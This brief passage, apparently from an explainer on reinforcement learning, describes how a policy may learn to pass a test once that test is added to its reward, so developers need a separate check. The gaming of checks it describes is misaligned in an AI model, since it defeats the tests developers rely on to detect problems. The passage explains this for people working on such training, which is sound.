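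The same can happen with any measure that a developer adds to the reward after it has exposed a problem. For example, a test for negative answers is useful for detecting a problem as long as passing it doesn't increase the reward. Once the test is part of the reward, the policy may learn to pass it in a way the developer didn't intend, and the developer needs a different check to detect this.
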